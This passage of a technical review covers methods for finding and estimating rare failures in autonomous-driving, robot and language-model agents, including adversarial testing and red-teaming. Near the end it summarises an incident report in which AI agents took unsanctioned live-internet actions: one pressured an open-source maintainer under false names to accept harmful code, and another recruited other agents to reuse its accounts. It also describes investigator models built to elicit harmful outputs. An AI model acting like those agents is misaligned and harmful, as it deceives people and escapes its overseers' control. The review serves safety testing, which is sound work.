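Suppose the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1 and, in episodes that crash, average 1 at the critical steps and 0 elsewhere. Both estimates then average 60, but editing cuts the standard deviation from 632 to 35. For the signal to at least equal the noise, the adversary would have to average 111 such crashes without editing but would need only one with it.

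A safe episode adds nothing to this simple estimate, with or without editing. But Feng and colleagues used PPO, which also relies on a learned estimate V of future reward. V starts out random, so even a safe episode adds noise at every step. PPO judges the action at step t by

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ_(t+2) + …, with δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

Here r_t is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly the influence of later steps fades. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a crash at step 1,000 affects A₉₈₀ with a weight of 0.36 and A₇₀₀ with a weight of only 2 in 10 million. Editing treats the critical steps as consecutive, so the weight of the crash becomes 1 at step 980, 0.95 at step 700 and 0.90 at step 300.

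Feng and colleagues compared training on a three-lane highway with and without editing uncritical steps out of the data. The adversary controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise. Editing removed 80.5% of the episodes entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The adversary trained on the edited data learned to cause crashes, while the one trained on all the data made no progress. In one crash, a vehicle cut in front of the tested car and made it brake, which opened a gap. After 28 uncritical steps, another vehicle changed lanes into the gap.

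The paper also infers that editing removed about 99.3% of the gradient's variance. That figure relies on the theorem's assumption that squared gradients are as large at uncritical steps as at critical ones. The edited version had extra information in the comparison, because the criticality measure encodes which situations lead to crashes. A comparison with an ordinary adversary that received criticality as a graded reward would have been fairer.

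### Learning how often to attack

An adversary that causes as many crashes as possible gives a poor estimate of the crash rate. For estimation, the network therefore sets only the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that a vehicle carries out a dangerous manoeuvre. The criticality measure selects the vehicle and the manoeuvre, and all other vehicles behave normally.

Importance weights, multiplied over the steps of an episode, then correct for the attacks. Suppose the three critical steps in the example each offer a cut-in with a normal probability of 0.001, and the network raises it to 0.2. If the vehicle cuts in only at the last of them, the weight is

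(0.999/0.8) · (0.999/0.8) · (0.001/0.2) ≈ 0.0078,

so the crash counts as 0.0078 of a crash. The other 997 steps each contribute a factor of exactly 1, which avoids the explosion of weights that long scenarios usually cause.

The network's reward is

r = −C · W_π · W_b,

where C is 1 for a crash, W_π is the episode's weight under the network's policy, and W_b is its weight under the rule that generated the training episodes. The average of C · W_π · W_b over those episodes equals the average of C · W_π² under the network's own policy. That is the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change, so a higher reward means a more precise test.

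The training rule stays fixed and makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. If the network instead learned from episodes it generated itself, it could avoid penalties by never producing the crashes that carry large weights. When Feng and colleagues tried this, crashes became more common during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Only episodes with a crash have a nonzero reward, so the adversary still needs crashes to learn from. The fixed rule produces them by attacking where the surrogate model predicts danger, so the method makes up for the shortage of failures with prior knowledge about where crashes happen.

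### What the speed-up is measured against

The reported speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times is the reduction in the number of tests needed, relative to random testing in normal simulated traffic. Both methods run until the 90% confidence interval extends no more than 30% either side of the estimate. Random testing reaches that precision after about 30 crashes. The table shows the results for one simulated car on a three-lane highway.

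| Length of each test | Episodes removed from training | Random tests | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 92% | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 80% | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 59% | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| 25 km | 9% | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

Nearly every 25 km trip contains a critical moment, so editing removes few whole episodes, but it removes at least 99.7% of the steps at every trip length. The same trained traffic gave a speed-up of about 1,000 on a second car without retraining. The speed-up at a simulated German roundabout was 2,370. These speed-ups exclude the driving needed to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores.

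On a two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but cut the number of tests only 2,100-fold, because uneven weights meant the estimate needed around 290 crashes instead of 30. Feng and colleagues checked the estimate against 234 million random episodes, which at the measured rate contained about 37 crashes. This benchmark has an uncertainty of about 27%, so the check could not have revealed a modest bias, and it is weaker still for individual types of crash.

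The figure of 100,000 comes from tests with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. The car drove on two empty test tracks in Michigan while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with 25 million and 21 million for random testing. The random tests were not run, because they would have covered 100 million kilometres on the 4 km highway loop alone, so the estimates had no real-world benchmark.

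Two simplifications limit what the track results show. Feng and colleagues used simpler traffic models because the tests would still have taken around 10,000 laps with the full ones. The software also received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests covered its planning and control but not its ability to detect other vehicles. *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the announcement by the university's test centre, Mcity, gives the saving as a factor of 1,000 in its headline but as 99.99% of test miles in its text, which would be a factor of 10,000.

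### When the definition of critical is wrong

By the exact definition, a manoeuvre is critical if it changes the chance of a crash, even one a minute later. The measure used in practice covers only a short time ahead, such as one second. The cut-in that came 2.8 seconds before the other vehicle's lane change stayed in the data because it was dangerous in itself. But suppose a lorry moves into a position where it will hide a stopped car from view a minute later. No crash is possible within the next second, so editing would remove the lorry's move from the data, and the adversary could not learn to repeat it.

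Whether a state is critical also depends on what the adversary does next. The lorry's move matters only if a car later stops behind it, which an untrained adversary would rarely arrange. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), which applies the same idea to language-model agents, includes this dependence in its definition of a routine state. A state is routine under a given policy if no action the policy might take changes the distribution of the final reward. A tester who fixes the set of critical states before training may therefore miss some that a better adversary could exploit.

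As Liu and Feng warned, the training data must also include near misses. Dense reinforcement learning keeps every episode that contains a critical state, whether or not it ends in a crash. If it kept only the crashes, the learned estimate V would predict a crash from every critical state and could not distinguish attacks likely to succeed from those likely to fail.

A poor surrogate model can make the test inaccurate even when the time horizon is long enough. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated car in overtaking scenarios, using a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the rate found by random testing. A cautious surrogate avoids crashes that the tested car would have, so some dangerous moments get a criticality of zero and the traffic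 behaves normally there. Those crashes then occur only at their natural rate, so a test of practical length will usually underestimate the crash rate.

Yang and colleagues then combined three surrogates with different driving styles and used a form of dense reinforcement learning to adjust the mixture to the car under test. One of the three cars they tested had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. It needed 157 million tests with random testing, 5.7 million with an equal mixture of surrogates and 3.7 million with the adjusted mixture. Across the three cars, the equal mixture was 27 to 36 times faster than random testing, and the adjusted mixture was 43 to 46 times faster. These speed-ups were far below those in the *Nature* experiments, although the scenarios also differed.

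The convergence proof for this method assumes that the surrogates together flag every state that is critical for the tested car. This assumption is hard to meet for a learned agent, because a neural network might swerve at an unusual arrangement of cars that no formula for human driving treats as dangerous. No mixture of such formulas would lead the adversary there. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) still calculates criticality with a model of human driving in place of the tested car.

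Other researchers identify critical moments differently. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds a learned classifier of critical states to adaptive stress testing. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), a paper on training a driving agent, gives high scores to moments when a human driver did something rare, such as braking hard. This scoring method requires no crash model, but a tester who applied it to the agent's own actions would miss a crash in which the agent kept driving straight.

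No independent group appears to have repeated the *Nature* experiments. *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process* (2024) applies the editing step to perception failures in underground car parks, but it assumes that removing uncritical states leaves the chance of failure almost unchanged. One could test this assumption directly by taking an agent with a known failure that starts in an apparently harmless state and checking whether an adversary trained on edited data still finds it.

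## Exploring when no reward points towards failure

For some failures, a tester cannot measure progress until the failure happens. A crash may require several harmless-looking events in the right order, where the early ones do not show up in any miss distance or surrogate model. The tester can then reward the search for reaching situations it has not seen before. These rewards are plentiful at the start, when almost everything is new.

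This can save a great deal in the earlier example of a failure that requires one exact sequence of 17 two-way choices, which random testing produces once in 131,072 attempts. Suppose that each correct disturbance leads to a recognisably new situation, like the next room in a corridor, and that a wrong one ends the attempt. A search that stores every room it reaches can start its next attempt from any of them. With k rooms stored, it picks the furthest one with probability 1/k and then chooses correctly half the time, so reaching the next room takes 2k attempts on average. The whole corridor takes

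2 · (1 + 2 + … + 17) = 306 attempts.

For 34 steps, the figure is 1,190 instead of 17 billion.

The saving depends on most sequences leading to a few situations. If every sequence led to a different situation, there would be 131,072 new ones at the last step alone, and novelty would not help the search choose among them.

### Go-Explore

The usual way to reward novelty is a bonus that shrinks with repeated visits, such as 1/√N for a situation visited N times. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways such bonuses can fail.

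They call the first one detachment. A learner explores halfway along one branch, switches to another by chance, and uses up the bonuses there. It no longer earns bonuses on the path back to the first branch, so the rest of that branch stays unexplored. The second is derailment. Learning algorithms add random actions to discover new behaviour, and these also disrupt the return to a promising place. If 5% of actions are random and the way back takes 100 exact steps, the learner completes it in 0.6% of attempts.

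Go-Explore avoids both problems by storing the way back. It groups similar situations into cells and keeps an archive of every cell reached, together with a route to it. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring those that it has seldom visited or that recently led somewhere new.
2. Return to that cell without any random actions.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
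4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one is shorter or scores better.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested this on two Atari games known for rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. The best earlier methods with novelty bonuses averaged about 11,500 points, and a standard tree search scored 0. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 when its cells were screen images shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels, and 666,474 when they were based on the character's position, room, level and keys.

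The other game, Pitfall, resembles a failure search with a likelihood term. It has 32 rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions carry a small penalty. Earlier agents learned to stand still or pace near the start, much as an adversary penalised for unlikely disturbances learns not to disturb the traffic. No earlier method had scored above zero on average without human demonstrations or a deterministic test. Go-Explore averaged 59,494 points with cells based on position and room.

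Returning to a cell is easy only if the simulator can restore a saved state or always responds to the same actions in the same way. In a failure search, the agent under test must also repeat its behaviour, so the tester has to fix any randomness in its choice of actions. A failure found this way may depend on how that randomness was fixed, so the tester should rerun it with other settings. If the simulator can't restore saved states, the tester must replay the episode from the start for each return. Exploring the last 20 steps of a 100-step episode then requires replaying the first 80 steps each time. On a real robot, small physical variations can make an exact return impossible.

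### Training backwards from a failure

The first route found to a failure is rarely the most likely one, and it may include many odd disturbances that did not contribute to the failure. Go-Explore's second phase improves the route with the backward algorithm (Salimans and Chen, 2018). Training begins at the last step of the stored route. The starting point moves back one step each time the learner does at least as well from there as the stored route did, until the learner can manage the whole episode.

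In the swerving example, a crash takes six swerves in a row, each with probability 0.1, so an untrained adversary almost never causes one from the normal start. If training starts after the fifth swerve, only one more is needed, so an adversary with a single chance to swerve causes a crash in about one episode in ten. Once it has learned to swerve there, moving the start back by one swerve adds only one choice it hasn't learned, so crashes stay frequent at every stage.

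The same training can remove unnecessary disturbances. If the stored route has 11 swerves but only six matter, replacing one of the other five with a hold makes the sequence nine times as likely, and replacing all five makes it about 59,000 times as likely.

### A car and a pedestrian

In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tried this on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car chose its speed using a hand-written rule, not a trained policy. At each step, the adversary set six numbers: two components each for the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and the error in the measured velocity.

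The experiments compared Go-Explore with Monte Carlo tree search and with deep reinforcement learning, in which PPO trained a neural network to choose the disturbances. All three used the reward of adaptive stress testing, which in the easy version included the optional penalty for the final distance between car and pedestrian.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | Yes | No | No |
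| Pedestrian's starting distance from the middle of the lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Length of episode | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Found failures | None | None |
| Tree search | Found failures | Found failures | None |
| Go-Explore | Found failures | Found failures | Found failures |

With a distance reward, deep reinforcement learning found the most likely failures and Go-Explore found the least likely. Without that reward, deep reinforcement learning found no failures in its 100 iterations. Tree search still did better than Go-Explore in the medium version, but only Go-Explore succeeded in the hard one.

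The medium version changed the reward and also started the pedestrian further away than the easy version did. Koren and Kochenderfer had designed the easy version so that average disturbances already caused a collision. Running the medium version with a distance reward would have shown how much the reward mattered.

The medium and hard versions make a cleaner comparison because both cover the same five seconds and differ only in the number of steps. Tree search and Go-Explore explored with disturbances drawn uniformly at random, and these partly cancel out. When the steps are half as long, the typical total change in the pedestrian's speed falls by a factor of √2. In a rough calculation with normal noise, a total change that was three standard deviations from the mean would now be 4.2 standard deviations away, and about 120 times rarer. An archive helps because the search can keep a promising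 sequence of disturbances and add to it.

But this archive was cruder than the one for Atari. To treat the simulator as a black box, Koren and Kochenderfer defined a cell by the step number and the rounded disturbance at that step. Two episodes with the same disturbance at step 30 shared a cell even if the pedestrian was in a different place. If each of the six numbers in a disturbance had ten possible values, a single step would have a million cells, and almost every disturbance would count as new.

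The choice of cell did not depend on novelty alone either. Its weight was an estimate of future reward multiplied by

1 + 0.1/√(times chosen + 0.001) + 0.3/√(times seen + 0.001),

leaving out a negligible constant. A cell that the search has seen once and never chosen gets a factor of 4.5. After one choice the factor drops to 1.4, and after 100 visits and 100 choices it is 1.04. Novelty therefore gives each cell a strong first chance, after which the reward estimate decides. A tester who copies this rule must first shift the estimates so that they are positive, because rewards in adaptive stress testing are never above zero.

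The experiment was small. Each method ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500, which is about 1,000 episodes in the medium version if the batch size counts steps and 50,000 if it counts episodes. The paper doesn't report variation between repeated runs or a result for random testing. Uniform sampling makes extreme disturbances far more common than in normal use, so it alone might have found some of the same failures.

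Backward training improved the likelihood of the failures that each of the three methods found. In the easy version, it brought tree search and deep reinforcement learning close to the best possible score. But it used batches ten times as large as those in the original searches, so part of the improvement may come from the extra simulation.

### New situations or better use of old ones

A tester could train the adversary more often on the most useful episodes already recorded, instead of looking for new situations. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026) compared the two approaches in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, as part of research aimed at drug design. A GFlowNet is a neural network that builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. In a failure search, the object would be a scenario, and failures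 would have a high reward.

Their test used artificial scores for all 65,536 strings of eight letters from a four-letter alphabet. Because every string had a score, they could measure exactly what share of the high-reward regions, called modes, each network covered. Half of every training batch came from the network's own current samples, and the source of the other half varied between versions. Every version covered essentially all the modes when good strings were common, but coverage differed sharply between versions when good strings were rare. The ranges below cover four ways of calculating the reward.

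| Source of the other half of each batch | Share of modes covered |
|---|---|
| Strings drawn at random | 99.8% to 100% |
| Strings proposed by a second network | 98.7% to 99.9% |
| More of the network's own samples | 17% to 81% |
| Past strings, favouring high rewards | 39% to 76% |
| Past strings, contrasting good with bad | 35% to 72% |

In the hardest case, 92% of strings had the same tiny reward. A network trained only on its own samples could settle on one worthless string and match its reward perfectly. Its training error was then zero, so training did not lead it to try other strings. Replaying past strings helped somewhat in this case but did worse than no replay in the other three, because the record covered only regions the network had already visited.

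A good overall fit also hid the missing modes. In the hardest case, the network that replayed high-reward strings matched the target distribution better on average than the one given random strings, but it covered only 39% of the modes, while the other covered nearly all of them. A tester who uses such a network to estimate p could therefore miss whole groups of failures even when the usual measure of fit looks good.

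The coverage figures will not carry over to most failure searches, because this world was small enough to search exhaustively. With batches of 64 strings, half of them random, 4,000 training steps draw about 128,000 random strings, nearly twice the number of possible strings. In a driving simulator, adding random scenarios to each batch amounts to random testing, with all the computation that requires. The study supports looking beyond the record, but a large scenario space needs a better method than uniform sampling.

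### Keeping many kinds of failure

An adversary that finds one failure often keeps producing small variations on it. Quality-diversity search instead collects scenarios that differ in chosen features. Its best-known form, MAP-Elites, divides the ranges of a few features into a grid. For a driving agent, these might be traffic density and road curvature. Each cell keeps the best scenario found so far within its ranges, where "best" could mean the lowest reward for the agent.

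The search picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly, runs the agent, and finds the cell that the new scenario belongs to. It keeps the new scenario if the cell is empty or if the new scenario is better than the one stored there. Scenarios compete only within a cell, so a severe crash on a sharp bend cannot replace a milder one on a straight road. Stored scenarios also help the search reach new cells, since a small change to one may produce a scenario that belongs in an empty neighbouring cell.

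Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, used features of the agent's behaviour rather than of the scenario. For a lunar lander, these were its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. They gave MAP-Elites the agent's total reward as a graded score to minimise. They also tested novelty search, which looks for behaviour unlike any seen before without using the score, and MDPFuzz, which favours episodes with unfamiliar sequences of states. They ran each method for 5,000 tests with each of ten random seeds.

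| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

Novelty search sometimes found the most failures, but its results varied widely between runs and depended on the chosen features. With four pairs of features on the walker, it ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more, while MAP-Elites found more than random testing with all four. Random testing found enough failures in these tasks to provide a baseline, so the study does not show how well either method would find a failure that occurs once in 110,000 episodes.

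The diversity of the failures depended on how it was measured. On the lunar lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more behaviour cells than random testing, but the final states of its failed landings were closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest this happened because the craft first touched down in different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape.

### Mistakes by a football-playing agent

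In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) applied quality-diversity search to TiZero, a policy for simulated 11-a-side football trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. Their method, MADRID, defines each scenario by 42 numbers, which are the starting coordinates of 20 players and the ball. Its archive divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts scenarios by the cell where the ball starts.

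Like PAIRED, MADRID uses regret to filter out hopeless positions. The comparison players were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. The archive had a separate set of cells for each player, 8,160 cells in total. Scoring a goal counted as 1, conceding one as −1 and no goal as 0. The search estimated regret from four repetitions of at most 128 steps each, compared with 3,000 steps for a full game.

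In about 90% of the scenarios that MADRID found, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero from the same position. The weaker player scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. On random starting positions, the average regret was slightly below zero. A version of MADRID that kept the archive but generated every new scenario from scratch did almost as well at first, then fell behind because it could not build on scenarios it had already found.

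The archive revealed several weaknesses. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could score by walking slowly past three of them. An adversary that stopped at its first reliable way to score might have found only one of these weaknesses.

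Luck may have inflated the 90% and 70%, because an archive keeps the highest of many noisy estimates. If two players are equally good and each scores half the time from some position, four runs each will still give a regret of at least 0.75 about 3.5% of the time. Among 100 such scenarios in one cell, the chance that at least one has a regret that high is 97%. Rerunning the stored scenarios with fresh randomness would remove this bias.

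MADRID also had plenty of feedback from goals. Its success shows that an archive can keep different failures separate once the search has a usable signal, but not that diversity alone can find rare failures.

### Searches on robot policies

Recent work applies the same approach to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on ten pick-and-place tasks. With the standard settings, the models succeeded in 96% to 98% of trials. The search changed 25 numbers that set colours and the positions of objects, the camera and the light. A correction step kept each scene consistent with its instruction, so a bowl described as next to a plate stayed near it.

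The method, Q-DEG, ran each scenario four times and used the share of failures as the scenario's score. It set the score to zero if all four runs failed, to avoid scenarios that might be impossible. This left only four possible scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In an ordinary archive, a second scenario with a score of 0.75 would be no improvement over the first, so the optimiser would receive many improvement values of zero.

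Q-DEG makes this feedback more gradual by giving each cell a threshold t that starts at 0. A scenario with failure rate P receives a reward of P − t, and t then moves a tenth of the way towards P if P is higher. In a given cell, the first scenario with P = 0.75 receives 0.75, the second 0.675, and the eleventh about 0.26. The optimiser can still learn from repeated failures, but the falling reward pushes it towards less explored cells. If the agent almost never fails, however, P − t would be zero in every cell and provide no novelty signal.

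Each search had 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenarios. Q-DEG's scenarios were more varied than those from a search that only maximised failure. Q-DEG found about as many usable failures as that search on two models and more on π₀.₅, the model with the highest success rate on the standard tasks. Drawing settings uniformly from the whole permitted range worked poorly because the models usually failed every run. It produced no usable scenarios for one model, 29 for another and 179 for π₀.₅. Spreading scenarios widely can therefore produce many failures that reveal little about what the agent should have been able to do.

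Variety also helped when Zhao and colleagues retrained the models on the models' own successful runs in the difficult scenes. Averaged over the standard tasks and three sets of difficult ones, one model's success rate rose from 61% to 79% with Q-DEG's scenarios, but only to 65% with those from the failure-only search. For π₀.₅ the difference was small, with 81% for Q-DEG and 79% for the failure-only search.

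The wording of an instruction can also be the scenario. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an archive with eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as slang, rare vocabulary or needless adverbs. A model that reads both text and images rewrote stored instructions, and a language model assigned each rewrite to a style. A robot that could follow the instruction "push coke can" missed the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

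The score was s(1 − s), where s is the robot's success rate. It is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails, which discourages instructions that no longer describe the task. But for a robot that fails once in 100,000 runs, the score is about 1 in 100,000, so the search would receive almost no feedback. On one set of tasks, the robots ignored the instruction and recognised what to do from the starting image alone, so even a full archive of wording styles could reveal little there.

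### Choosing what counts as new

Searching for novelty alone would work well in the one-dimensional example, where the agent fails above 4.286. If the tester divides the range from −6 to 6 into 12 cells, a search that fills them all must enter the failing region. In the version with 1,000 coordinates, only the first matters, so a search that used two of the others as features would fill its grid without revealing which direction leads to failure.

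Using every coordinate is not practical either. With ten divisions per feature, two features make 100 cells, six make a million and 25 make 10^25. Measuring novelty by distance instead of cells also works poorly with many coordinates. For random points with 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates, distances average about 45 with a standard deviation of about 1, so nearly every new scenario is about equally far from the others.

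Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by compressing the robot model's internal activity from between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers to two, which kept about half of the variation between scenes. The method also required access to the model's internals, which a black-box tester doesn't have. Compression can put unrelated failures in the same cell, where MAP-Elites keeps only one of them. Grids with different features would separate some of these failures but would require more episodes.

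Novelty also doesn't depend on how likely a scenario is. In the one-dimensional example, finding x = 5.9 counts as much as finding x = 4.3, although 4.3 is about 3,500 times as likely in normal use. The tester can keep the most likely failure in each cell instead of the most severe, or refine each failure with backward training. Neither remedy helps until the search has found a failure. Before then, the tester's choice of features largely determines which parts of the scenario space the search explores.

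## Rare failures of language models and language-model agents

When the agent under test is a language model, the scenario is text, such as a user's question or a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. A language-model agent also uses tools, so its scenario may include a computer, a network or a set of accounts. *PropensityBench*, for example, gives models simulated dangerous capabilities in 5,874 scenarios with 6,648 tools to see whether they would take harmful actions.

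Testers usually use another language model, the judge, to decide whether an answer is dangerous or an action unauthorised, because no formula like the aircraft separation rule can do this. The judge reads the output and returns a verdict or a grade.

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. If the model's weights are public, a tester can read those probabilities and calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear, which a tester cannot do with a driving agent in a black-box test.

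### What plain sampling can see

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. The worst of them targeted a piece of open-source software. An agent tried to get harmful code accepted there and used false names to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused.

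If a behaviour never occurs in 122 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/122), or 2.4%. This is the exact form of the rule of three, which *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also uses for language models. A behaviour that occurs in 2.4% of runs therefore has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 122 runs. The chance is 11% for a behaviour that occurs in 1 run per 1,000, and 1.2% for one that occurs in 1 per 10,000.

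The bound is much weaker for each model separately. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs, but each had only about nine runs, and a model that misbehaves 28% of the time would still have a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of them.

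These calculations assume that runs are independent, but AISI's runs were not. The agents had access to the live internet, which a tester cannot reset between episodes the way they can reset a simulator. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained line of activity, so the 10 runs do not provide 10 independent pieces of evidence about how often the behaviour starts.

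The figure of 10 in 122 is also not an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake.

### Investigator models and the propensity bound

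An investigator is a language model trained to act as the adversary by writing prompts that bring out a stated behaviour in another model. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) first trained a reverse model to propose prompts for a given behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to make its prompts more likely to produce that behaviour in the tested model. Further rounds of training pushed the investigator towards prompts that earlier rounds had missed. This keeps the prompts varied, which is also why quality-diversity search keeps an archive.

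Li and colleagues used investigator models to write prompts that cause language models to fail. The prompts elicited 100% of a standard set of harmful behaviours, and elicited false statements at a rate of 85%. These rates don't show how often ordinary users would encounter a failure, because ordinary users aren't usually trying to cause one.

If the tester wants the model to produce one exact sentence, the likelihood of that sentence is an easy reward to calculate. Likelihood is harder to calculate if many different answers would count, as with "encourages the user to harm themselves". The investigator then has to sample answers and have a judge score them. This makes the reward sparse again, because nearly every prompt scores zero if the behaviour is rare.

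Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the propensity bound (PRBO) in 2025 to deal with sparse failure signals. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the lab describes sampling from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward, which is a lower bound on the target model's propensity for the behaviour.

The standard way to obtain such a bound is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Let M(y | x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer y to prompt x, and let c(y) be the judge's grade, between 0 and 1. The investigator wants to raise R(x), the average grade of the model's own answers. If a proposal model q writes the answers instead, then

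log R(x) = log E[c(y) · M(y | x) / q(y | x)] ≥ E[log c(y) + log M(y | x) − log q(y | x)],

with y drawn from q. The right-hand side can be estimated from answers that show the behaviour, even if the tested model has never produced one. The tester only has to look up how probable the tested model finds them.

Suppose only two answers count as failures, and the tested model gives them with probabilities of 4 and 1 in a million, so the true value of R is 5 in a million. A proposal that samples the first answer 80% of the time and the second 20% gives a bound of exactly 5 in a million. An even split gives 4 in a million, and the reverse split gives 2.2 in a million. If a new prompt doubles both probabilities, all three bounds double, so the investigator can tell that the new prompt elicits failures more often. Sampling 100 answers with either prompt would almost certainly produce no failures.

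According to a profile of the lab in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce trained investigator models to write realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The objective has to include realism, because otherwise an investigator could earn a high reward with a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful sentence. The method also requires M(y | x), the probability that the model outputs y given prompt x, so an outside tester cannot use it on a model whose output probabilities are unavailable.

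The bound applies to one prompt. To calculate p, a tester must also know how often users write prompts like it.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of that problem. They drew random prompts from a fixed distribution and asked how often the model's most probable next token was a particular target token. Since the model always chose its most probable token, the prompt alone determined the outcome.

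The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of prompt, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. For each combination, about 4.3 billion random prompts were used to measure the true probabilities of the output tokens, and 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion were then picked as targets. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random testing would usually miss a given target token.

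Two of their methods used importance sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit wins. The target token's logit z(x) is therefore a ready-made graded measure of failure. The more flexible method, MHIS, draws prompts from

q(x) ∝ p_X(x) · exp(z(x)/T),

where a lower T concentrates the search on prompts with high logits. It moves through these prompts by changing one token at a time. The simpler method, ITGIS, adjusts the probabilities at each position separately, so it cannot learn that two tokens matter only in combination.

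The other two methods run the model on ordinary prompts, record its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) or its logits, and extrapolate from them, without searching for a failing prompt. The better one, QLD, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It treats the parts as independent and combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

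For instance, suppose the model outputs the target token only if a and b are both unusually high, and each is that high in 1 prompt out of 10,000. On average, about 6.6 of the recorded prompts will have a high a and about 6.6 a high b, but probably none will have both. Combining every recorded a with every recorded b gives about 43 artificial successes in 4.3 billion pairs, or 1 in 100 million, which is correct if a and b are independent. If they tend to be high together, the estimate is too low.

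Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ against the true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD on average. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. A simple extrapolation that fitted a normal distribution to the gap between logits was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

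In this comparison, importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester could not make this adjustment in practice, because they would not know those probabilities.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) dropped the adjustment and used a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. On the same benchmark, the ITGIS and MHIS estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

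The paper's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model fails when the score reaches zero. The method makes small random changes to activations rather than text, because replacing even one word can have a large effect. It also uses a fitted model of which activations are normal.

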